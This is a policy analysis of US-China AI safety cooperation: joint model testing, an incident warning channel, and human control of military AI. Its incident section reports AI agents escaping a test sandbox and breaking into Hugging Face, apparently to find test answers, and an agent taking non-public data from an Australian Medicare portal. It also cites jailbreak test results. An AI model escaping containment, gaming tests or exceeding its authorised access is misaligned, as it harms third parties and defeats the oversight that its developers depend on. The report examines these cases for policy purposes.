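American laboratories publish more about their models' dangerous abilities, but no comprehensive federal law requires it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release safety reports with some of their major models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared laboratories' own rules and found that laboratories typically plan to test models during training, before release and afterwards. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

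Safety practices vary widely within each country. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* rated OpenAI best at assessing risk because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. They gave failing overall grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns for stricter safety measures and grades partly on what companies disclose, so a company that discloses little may score worse than its testing deserves.

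The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and competition. It develops test methods and examines models under voluntary agreements with companies. In 2024, OpenAI let the institute and its British counterpart test the o1 model before release. Allies can therefore share access even to an unreleased model if the company agrees.

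A Chinese laboratory would have particular reason to be wary of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, because the department also decides on chip exports. Telling CAISI how well its newest model performed might give the department evidence for tighter controls. Moving such talks to another department would help only if the Chinese side believed that the results would stay there.

The two systems could complement each other. Chinese regulators can order companies to run a test, but Chinese developers have published little about pathogens or loss of control. American laboratories have published more about testing for these risks. An exchange between officials alone would miss much of the knowledge in both countries.

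### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. When it combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also compared price and performance and checked how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. It later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and censorship.

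Part of CAISI's testing of DeepSeek was plainly safety work. A model that helps with crimes after a simple trick endangers Chinese users as well as American ones, and DeepSeek could use the finding to improve its safeguards. CAISI also ran the same tests on American models, which showed that not all models had the weakness. Chinese developers had published few results of their own, so the American figures filled a gap.

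CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek also compared prices, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested for Chinese Communist Party claims, which served a political aim. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed CAISI to examine Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. CAISI later estimated how far DeepSeek lagged behind the frontier, which was obviously useful to officials who set export controls.

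These tests were therefore both safety work and competition. An American think tank's *Red Lines* (2026) called China's advanced AI systems "a serious and growing threat" to national security. If officials cite CAISI's findings mainly to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets, Chinese developers will gain little by helping it test more accurately. They may even try to make their models look safer in its tests than they are.

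Chinese officials also treat American models as a threat. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. His ministry could not test these models as thoroughly as CAISI could test DeepSeek's, because neither American model's parameters are public.

Other testers have kept safety work more separate from competition. Fangcun found serious weaknesses in a DeepSeek model, yet the state newspaper Global Times still published an approving interview with Fangcun's staff. Fangcun said it wanted to expose problems across the industry. Concordia runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and measures their models' risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*).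 According to a May 2026 summary in Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

CAISI could do something similar without giving up its own tests. It could report jailbreaks to DeepSeek before publishing them, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws, and put its comparisons of price and political content in a separate report. DeepSeek would not learn how to build a better model from either step. Quick publication of flaws in open-weight models does, however, warn people who have already downloaded a faulty version.

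### The exchange Bessent announced

Bessent described the plan at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight of them. His phrase "best practices" suggests general methods rather than test questions or access to models. General methods are among the safer subjects for cooperation, by Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning.

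It is less clear whose practices he meant. In May, Bessent had said that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the planned protocol and then spread them around the world (AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). That is close to the assessment system defined by the United States alone that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would refuse. An equal exchange of methods would also require American officials to hear how Chinese officials test for forbidden content.

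*AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a new official group on AI safety standards, proposed exploring whether countries could recognise each other's test results. He raised the idea at the group's first meeting, on 31 March. A Chinese expert committee has also suggested shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Mutual recognition would save companies from repeating tests in each market, but governments would have to trust results they had not produced. They might accept results on a translation program's reliability long before they accepted results on pathogen risks.

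Some Americans suspect that Beijing mainly wants information. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council says in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China used the Biden-era talks mainly to learn about the United States. She would judge how serious China is by whether it sends technical experts. That test is reasonable but imperfect, because experts are also better than diplomats at gathering technical information. The United States can protect its information better through its own choice of what to put on the agenda than through China's choice of delegates.

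In a cautious first session, the two sides could discuss how many volunteers a pathogen study needs, how to choose a harmless exercise and what result should delay a model's release. They could also each test the same open-weight model on harmless questions and compare scores. If the scores differed, they would learn something about their testing methods without revealing anything about their newest models.

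There is no public sign that such an exchange has begun. Bessent came back from Shenzhen nine days after his speech with an understanding on military decisions. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced an agreement on testing or named the laboratories or testing bodies that would take part.

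## Warning each other of AI incidents

The two governments have gone further on warnings than on testing, at least on paper. According to the White House fact sheet of 25 September 2026, they agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz quotes this phrase, which the fact sheet does not define.

On 21 September Bessent told CNBC that the "incident line" would come with protocols, so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. He gave uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in his November speech he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected each government to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

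That still leaves most of the arrangement open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert. "Swift" could mean an hour or a week. Reuters' account of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen, carried by The Straits Times, includes his comments on military decisions and chips but does not mention the channel. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working.

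American policy may limit how much detail the two sides can add. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A warning restricts nobody, so it is easily compatible with his position. A shared definition of an incident, backed by a legal duty on companies to report, comes closer to the global governance he rejects.

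### Accident, attack or third party

In an AI accident, a system causes harm or enters a network without authorisation, and nobody intended it to. In a deliberate attack, one government uses AI against the other. In a third-party attack, criminals, terrorists or another state use a model they have stolen, downloaded or manipulated to bypass its safeguards.

A government harmed by an AI incident needs to know whether it was an accident, a deliberate attack by the other government, or an attack by a third party. After an accident it wants the operator to stop the system, while after an attack by the other government it may retaliate. If a third party was responsible, both governments have a reason to look for the culprit together. Bessent's two examples cover accidents and third parties. They sensibly leave out attacks by the other government, since a government that has ordered an attack will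 not announce it.

All three can look the same to the victim, who sees commands, network addresses and user accounts. These show what the intruder did, but most of the evidence of intent is in the instructions the system received, which are on the operator's computers.

Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in. It correctly concluded that the intruders were autonomous agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out many steps on their own. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not know which model had powered them, or even whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or got round the safeguards on a commercial one.

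The agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that they had used other people's accounts, one of them as a relay. Part of the trail therefore led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and shown no interest in anything a human thief could sell. This was a clue to what the intruder was, although a spy might have done the same.

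Some incidents fit more than one category. If an intelligence agency sends an agent into a foreign ministry's network and the agent spreads by itself to a hospital, the first intrusion is an attack and the second is an accident. A criminal gang might also run a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers. The traffic would seem to come from the United States and the model from China, though neither government is involved. If each side reports incidents involving its own models, Beijing would have to report this one, but the Chinese developer cannot see who is running a model it has published. An American company that sells access to a closed model can at least search its own records.

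### Two slow warnings in 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion began during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Earlier, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

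| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the intrusion | 16 July | Late September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that counted the ten days from the start of the attack. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert drew their attention to their own agents. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compared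 findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same series of tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

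OpenAI was slower to report the Medicare breach, even counting from when it found it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in a review of past tests, and another 29 to report it. It emailed the report at 2.42 am Australian time to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

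About 92 days passed between the intrusion and the news reaching the prime minister's office. A good channel could have shortened only the last 38 days, after the intrusion was noticed. Australia is an American ally, so a Chinese agency could hardly expect quicker treatment from an American company unless somebody had arranged it in advance.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

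### What a working channel needs

Governments will often depend on companies to tell them that something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to **require major AI companies to report** serious incidents at home. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Bessent has called the Hugging Face breach "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", and wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may also tempt them to keep quiet about one while their lawyers study it. A reporting law could counter this by punishing delay more heavily than the accident.

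Existing rules meet part of the need. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, though there is a separate category for models that deceive their developers. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. The victim of an attack must make the report, but may not know where the attack came from.

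The two governments would then need a threshold for when to warn each other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two standards would apply differently to the 2026 cases. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's standard would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

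If the United States and China set a low threshold for reporting AI incidents, they would get warnings while there is still time to act. But many would concern minor matters, and with each one a country would be admitting to its rival that a laboratory had lost control of something. A high threshold would avoid this embarrassment but may delay a warning until the damage is done. The two countries could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging notices about any unauthorised access across the border and passing on only those that involve serious harm.

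**Technical contacts** on each side would have to receive these notices. Triolo would put dedicated staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The Medicare email shows why someone needs to watch the inbox at night. The two sides also need to appoint people with similar backgrounds. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between delegations for the trouble in Geneva in 2024, and a channel with an engineer at one end and a diplomat at the other would have the same problem. The staff will also need tools that let them analyse attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

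A warning should help the victim without revealing secrets. It could give the time of the incident, the addresses and accounts to block, whether the system is still running and when to expect an update. It need not name the model, describe its abilities or explain how it escaped. Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind, though he warns that distrust may hinder them. Triolo believes the channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect sensitive information.

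Software flaws are the hardest detail to leave out of a warning. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a commercial product, and the product's maker did not know the flaw existed. Other users of the product, including any in China, would want to know about such a flaw immediately, but anyone who knows about it can exploit it until the maker repairs it. OpenAI told the maker, and a government could likewise insist on telling the maker first and the other government once a repair is ready. Officials may find software flaws easier to discuss than most subjects. Kimmel asked veterans of official US-China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks, and using new models to repair open-source software was one of only two that they gave a better than even chance of progress.

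Finally, the staff need a rule for when to tell leaders. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. For lesser incidents, a president who is told too early may react to a guess. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

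Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with an easier step, a conversation in which each country explains how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The Hugging Face case would suit this conversation because the facts are public and no Chinese interests were at stake. Officials could ask each other whether they would have wanted a warning and, if so, on which day.

### The same agents in a Chinese hospital

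Suppose the agents look for their test answers in the network of a large hospital in Chengdu instead of on Hugging Face. In this example, the "channel" includes all five steps, and American laboratories must search their records when the government asks.

| Hour | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents get in with a password that someone left on a public website. Nobody notices. | The same |
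| 6 | Their activity overloads a server, and doctors lose access to test results. The hospital reports a cyberattack. | The same |
| 10 | Investigators find automated commands from rented American servers and no ransom demand. They suspect an American operation. | Investigators find the same evidence. China's technical contact sends the times and addresses to the American contact and asks about the source. |
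| 11 | Officials tell other hospitals to disconnect from the internet. | The American contact confirms receipt and asks the large laboratories to search their records. |
| 18 | Chinese state media blame the United States. Washington denies involvement, because it knows nothing about the test. | One laboratory finds a match and stops the test. |
| 20 | China's leaders discuss how to respond to what looks like an attack followed by a lie. | The American contact reports an accident, lists the accounts to block and promises an update in six hours. Both sides inform their leaders. |
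| 36 | The agents are still in the network. | The hospital has closed off the remaining access and is restoring its systems. |
| Day 9 | The laboratory discovers what its agents did, and Washington has to withdraw its denial. | Engineers on both sides are completing their reports. |

The channel helps by letting the victim ask a question, but it makes no difference in the first ten hours, because the laboratory has not noticed its own accident. The timetable also assumes that the laboratory finds the match seven hours after the request. In July, OpenAI took about a day after its own alert to find the link with Hugging Face. If the search took a week, the American contact could only keep answering that he did not know, which is also what a guilty government would say.

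China might also refuse to believe the notice, because a government caught in a deliberate attack would want to call it an accident. A warning is more convincing if it comes before any accusation and contains something the victim can check. If the Americans list an account that the hospital has not yet discovered, and the hospital's engineers then find it in their records, they have some reason to trust the rest of the notice. This doesn't prove that the intrusion was unintended, but the hospital can use the information either way.

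### The call China did not take

Warnings work only if the other side answers, and China has refused a call in a crisis before. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington believed was spying and Beijing described as a weather balloon blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, according to a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post. CNN (2023) reported three days later that China had declined.

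A Chinese defence ministry spokesman confirmed the refusal, saying the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue and exchanges" between the armed forces (The Washington Times, 2023). Kimmel points out that Austin had tried to use the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, and fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

The refusal came during the break in military contact that followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels, according to 24.hu's *Katonai forródrótot hoznak létre az USA és Kína hadseregei között* (2025). The two armed forces could already call each other in 2023, so another agreement to open a line is little evidence that Beijing would answer it.

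One argument for a technical line is that it might keep working when a political one fails. A minister who takes a call makes a public gesture towards the caller, and Beijing wanted to show anger when US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, about the Chinese balloon in 2023. An engineer can open a message without making such a gesture, and doesn't need a "proper atmosphere" to do it. Austin could also tell Wei little he needed to know, because China knew what its balloon was, whereas a hospital with an intruder in its network would badly want the list of accounts involved.

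Relations between Washington and Moscow offer some evidence that warning channels can survive periods of hostility. The yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement continued through the crises of 1979 and 1983. A 1988 agreement, closer in form to an AI incident channel, requires each country to notify the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The countries exchange these notices in writing through two centres that operate around the clock. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

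The United States and China have less of a record of warning each other. In September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although no agreement between them required it. But relations were calm at the time, and in 2022 the dispute over Taiwan had disrupted climate talks even though their subject was technical. Giving notice of a missile test is also easier than reporting an accident, because the test is planned and the notice doesn't admit a failure.

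Regular use might improve the odds. Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour, so each side would soon notice if the other stopped replying. The US and Chinese contacts could do the same once a day. If Beijing stopped replying during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, Washington would at least know before the next accident that it needed another way to deliver a warning.

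## Human control of military AI

Xi Jinping reached an understanding with Biden in Lima about AI and nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Xi reached another with Trump in Shenzhen about AI in all major military actions. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but the two governments have put much less of it in writing.

### Lima and Shenzhen compared

In the one-sentence Lima statement on nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had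 never made such a statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The nuclear statement has no definitions or penalties and is not legally binding, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to it.

The main public source for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November 2026.

| | Lima, 16 November 2024 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
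|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "any military decisions", "major military actions" or a "major military operation" |
| Role of people | "human control" | Humans "involved", AI not "autonomous" |
| American source | Written White House summary | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary with the same point | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control, with no limit on military systems |

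The Straits Times quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This covers even trivial decisions but lets the machine make them as long as a person is somehow involved. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is stricter but allows autonomy in minor ones. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which may cover only the start of an operation. On that reading, a system that chose its own targets on the third day of a war would break the first rule and perhaps the second, but not the third.

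Trump partly confirmed the account on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", The Epoch Times reported (Frudd, 2026). The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for more detail.

Xi's call in the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), repeated an earlier one. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he had said much the same about AI in general at the White House in September. Bessent may therefore have presented a familiar remark as a military agreement. Xi may also have agreed to more in private than his officials wanted to publish. Beijing did publish the nuclear point in 2024, so its silence on weapons in 2026 was probably deliberate.

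### Four degrees of human control

Human control means that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision, but people disagree about how much that person has to do. Suppose an army wants to destroy a group of enemy rocket launchers.

| What the person does | In the example | American category |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | An officer studies the images, picks the launchers and orders the strike | Semi-autonomous |
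| Approves a proposal | Software finds the launchers, and nothing fires until the officer agrees | Semi-autonomous |
| Can stop the machine | Software finds the launchers and fires, while the officer watches and can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Only sets the rules | A commander sends drones to destroy any launcher in one valley within two hours, and nobody can intervene | Autonomous |

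A person is "involved" in all four cases, so that word alone rules out very little. "Control" is stronger, and many people would say the commander in the last row doesn't have it once the drones have left.

In practice, a weapon can move from one row to another. If the radio link fails, an officer who could stop the machine no longer can. An officer who approves every proposal without checking it has, in effect, left the choice to the software.

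The Pentagon counts some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes hitting anything else unlikely. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how a crew fires it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse these terms, and warns that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy the weapons.

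### What American policy allows

The US Department of Defense set out its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It permits all four degrees of control, with more scrutiny for weapons that choose their own targets.

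Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. They check, among other things, that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that the armed forces have tested it realistically or plan to. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Weapons that attack only targets a person has picked are exempt, as are many supervised defences against incoming missiles.

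The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons. A program that draws up target lists might therefore not be covered, although a strike may depend more on that program than on the missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, found that the 2023 version of the directive changed little and called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The next version may change more. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon could meet that requirement without a person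 approving its targets if a general had authorised it to choose them.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. So when Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding, outsiders could not tell what the American rule on the same subject would soon be.

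### China's definition and the summits on military AI

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it teaches itself to do things that people did not expect. China considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war.

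Outside analysts generally assume that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable under China's definition. On that reading, the ban would not cover a drone that hunts people by itself but has an off switch. A weapon with all five features would be as dangerous to an army's own troops as to the enemy, so no sensible commander would order one. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) concludes that the definition lets China claim to support a ban that excludes the vast majority of systems an army might want.

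The United States has opposed a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons but publishes its procedure for reviewing them, while China does not seem to have published a comparable one. Lau's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* reports that both were among 98 countries that devised guidelines in 2019 under which humans remain responsible for autonomous weapons. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, countries in international talks have still not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

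The United States and China have both moved away from endorsing joint texts at a separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a general call to action. The United States also launched its own declaration on military AI there. By that November, 45 other countries had joined it, but China had not. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China did.

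Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that Beijing wants to counterbalance American efforts to set the standards and considers "responsible" a politically charged word. Yet Xi accepted the Lima statement two months after his government declined to endorse the Seoul text. He may find it easier to agree with an American president as an equal than to sign a document drafted by Washington and its allies.

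### The Shenzhen wording on hard cases

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, each will decide both questions for itself.

An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a list of ten targets has two seconds for each, enough to read a place name but not to question it. Her involvement still satisfies the principle, at least in Bessent's first wording. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about twenty seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender proposed as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts checked targets independently.

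More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew in Kuwait killed two British airmen after trusting a system that had mistaken their aircraft for an enemy missile. Commanders and their lawyers would decide whether twenty seconds was enough for the officer with the list. The American directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, but sets no minimum time. A useful rule would require that the officer be able to see why the software chose each target and to refuse any of them.

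Missile defence leaves even less time. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second, first visible 25 kilometres away, reaches a ship in 83 seconds. One flying three times as fast takes 28 seconds, and several may arrive together. Crews therefore switch the defences to automatic and watch, ready to stop them. Bessent's first wording covers this, and the crew satisfies it if switching on the system counts as involvement. His other two probably do not apply, because shooting down a missile is hardly a major action. The captain decides when to switch to automatic, under navy rules, and neither country would accept an agreement that took this choice away. But if the system shot down an airliner near Taiwan, an action treated as minor when the system was switched on would turn out to be major.

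Suppose a commander sends forty drones to destroy radars in a valley, and the enemy jams their radio link after ten minutes. Under the American directive, the drones must stop or ask an operator for instructions if they cannot keep to the time and area the commander intended. With the link jammed they cannot ask, but they may continue as long as they stay within those limits. The 2012 version of the directive barred some unmanned weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact, but the 2023 version omits that sentence. China's definition would not rule out the swarm either, because the swarm does not attack indiscriminately.

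A person launched the drones, so the attack satisfies Bessent's third wording. It does not satisfy his second if it counts as major, as an attack by forty drones clearing the way for bombers plausibly would. Whoever programmed the drones' response to jamming, perhaps months earlier, makes the real decision about human control. That person will be under pressure to let the drones continue, since an enemy can easily defeat drones that turn back whenever they lose contact.

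An AI agent ordered to map a port's computer network might then shut down the cranes on its own initiative. The American directive excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, said other policies already covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). China's definition covers only lethal weapons. But Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" covers the shutdown, and the agent would have broken the principle because no human decided to stop the cranes.

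Whether the attack was major depends on the damage, and the officers who run such operations would judge that in secret. They could not approve each of the thousands of steps an agent might take, but they could require approval before it damages anything. Neither country's published policy on autonomous weapons includes such a rule, so taking the Shenzhen wording seriously would add more here than in the other cases.

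The last case is software that warns of a nuclear attack. A president who orders retaliation because of a false warning has still made the decision himself, which satisfies both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding. Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as real ones, so an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being real. A president who has been told that the system is "99 per cent reliable" may think an alarm means an attack is almost certain. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false, although the warning system rated it highly reliable.

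The United States, Britain and France had earlier made a broader commitment to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover the warning software. Breaking Defense reported that Washington included this commitment in the first version of its 2023 declaration, then removed it to avoid deterring other countries from joining. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so each country's nuclear commanders can choose what the software may filter out before a person sees the data.

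### The push for faster weapons

Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star general or admiral would lead it, and it would spread autonomous and robotic weapons through the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He wants to test the weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

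The command is still a plan. A preparatory team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to set out how to create it, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Trump can create the command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may have to approve the special budget powers Hegseth wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited powers to buy equipment. Two months after the speech, the project's leaders issued deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to choose a nominee for commander by early January, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress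 as uncertain. Without waiting for the new command, the Army has ordered faster delivery of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 budget year.

The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits that companies set. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers of AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

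Some Pentagon AI projects lack clear oversight. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage.

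Chinese officers have written about decision speed for at least a decade. In 2016 Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which people could no longer keep up with combat and would have to hand most decisions to machines. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Other Chinese military writers insist that commanders must keep the final say. Such articles show what officers think about, but little about which weapons the army has or how it would use them.

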